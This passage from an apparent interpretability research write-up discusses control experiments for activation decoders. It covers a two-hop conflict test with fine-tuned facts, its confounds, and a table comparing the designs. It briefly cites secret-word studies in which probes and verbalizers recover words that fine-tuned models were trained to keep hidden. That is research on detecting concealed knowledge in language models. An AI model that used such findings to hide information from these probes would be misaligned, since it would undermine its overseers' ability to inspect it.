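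The decoder's standing preference for B is in both terms and largely cancels. Suppose the decoder gives Cook 5% and Nadella 60% with the fine-tuned model's activation, and 0.5% and 70% with the original model's. It outputs "Nadella" both times, but $\Delta$ is about 2.5, so the odds of Cook against Nadella have risen nearly twelvefold and fine-tuning has moved the activation towards Cook. The controls for guessing and enrichment are still necessary, because fine-tuning could have made Cook more prominent in every activation.

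### Confounds in the conflict test

Fine-tuning can change activations so that a decoder trained on the original model reads them badly, which might by itself explain a low number of A replies. One check is to include questions whose second fact is the same in both models, which should be as easy to decode after fine-tuning as before. Another is to have the inspected model read a sentence that states A outright. If the decoder can't report A even then, we can conclude little from its failure to report A elsewhere. The secret-word experiments are encouraging because Torrielli and colleagues applied verbalizers unchanged to fine-tuned copies and still recovered the hidden words at some positions. Training the decoder on the fine-tuned model's activations is a risky remedy because of the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found.

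The inspected model's old knowledge is another problem. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that models edited with existing methods tend to give the original answer to multi-hop questions, so a reply of "Nadella" could come from the inspected model's earlier fact and not from the decoder. An invented attribute avoids this. For example, the inspected model could learn that Microsoft's mascot is a heron, and the decoder that it is an otter. Neither model would have an older answer, and both words are familiar enough for the decoder to produce, unlike "Zephyrball". Repeating the experiment with the animals swapped would balance any difference in how easy they are to guess.

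Fine-tuned models may also overuse the words they have just learned. Shi found that, on questions where the new fact supplied only the bridge entity, models trained with two of the fine-tuning methods gave that entity as the answer in 25–56% of their errors. The guess rate for A therefore has to come from the fine-tuned model's activations, not the original's.

Finally, a model that has learned only one new fact may carry traces of it whatever the prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva could identify a model's secret word with linear probes even while the model answered unrelated requests, and they warn that the probes may have detected the particular fine-tuned copy instead of the concept. A decoder could likewise output "Tim Cook" because it detects the copy, without any inference from the question. Teaching all 200 conflicting facts to a single copy prevents this, because traits that stay the same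 across questions can't indicate which of the 200 answers a particular question requires.

### Comparison of the designs

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can exclude | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | Decoder and its prompt | Answers from the decoder's prompt and weights alone | Composition from premises in the activation |
| Activation from another question | Decoder, its prompt and the candidate answers | A general preference for certain answers | Composition from premises in the activation |
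| Text-only reader | Source text and question | Text inversion as the full explanation, if the reader fails | Inferences that the reader and the inspected model both make |
| No second relation | Decoder prompt and last token | The need for the full question, if the answer still appears | Whether enrichment or the decoder supplied the answer |
| Identical tokens, different context | Tokens that supply the activations | Answers based on those tokens alone | Recovery of earlier text |
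| Late insertion or weak reader | Inspected model and its activation | A hop by the reader, if the answer appears | Enrichment, and answers the reader misses |
| Control task | Activations and type of probe | Memorised training labels as the full explanation | Facts the reader learned in pretraining |
| Intervention on the inspected model | Source prompt and the model's weights | Decoded content that the model doesn't use | Content that the intervention itself adds |
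| Two-hop conflict test | First fact and decoder prompt | The decoder's own second fact, when the reply is A | Enrichment, and inferences hidden behind B |
| Conflict test with and without the second relation | First fact, decoder prompt and last token | Enrichment as the full explanation for A | Inferences hidden behind B |
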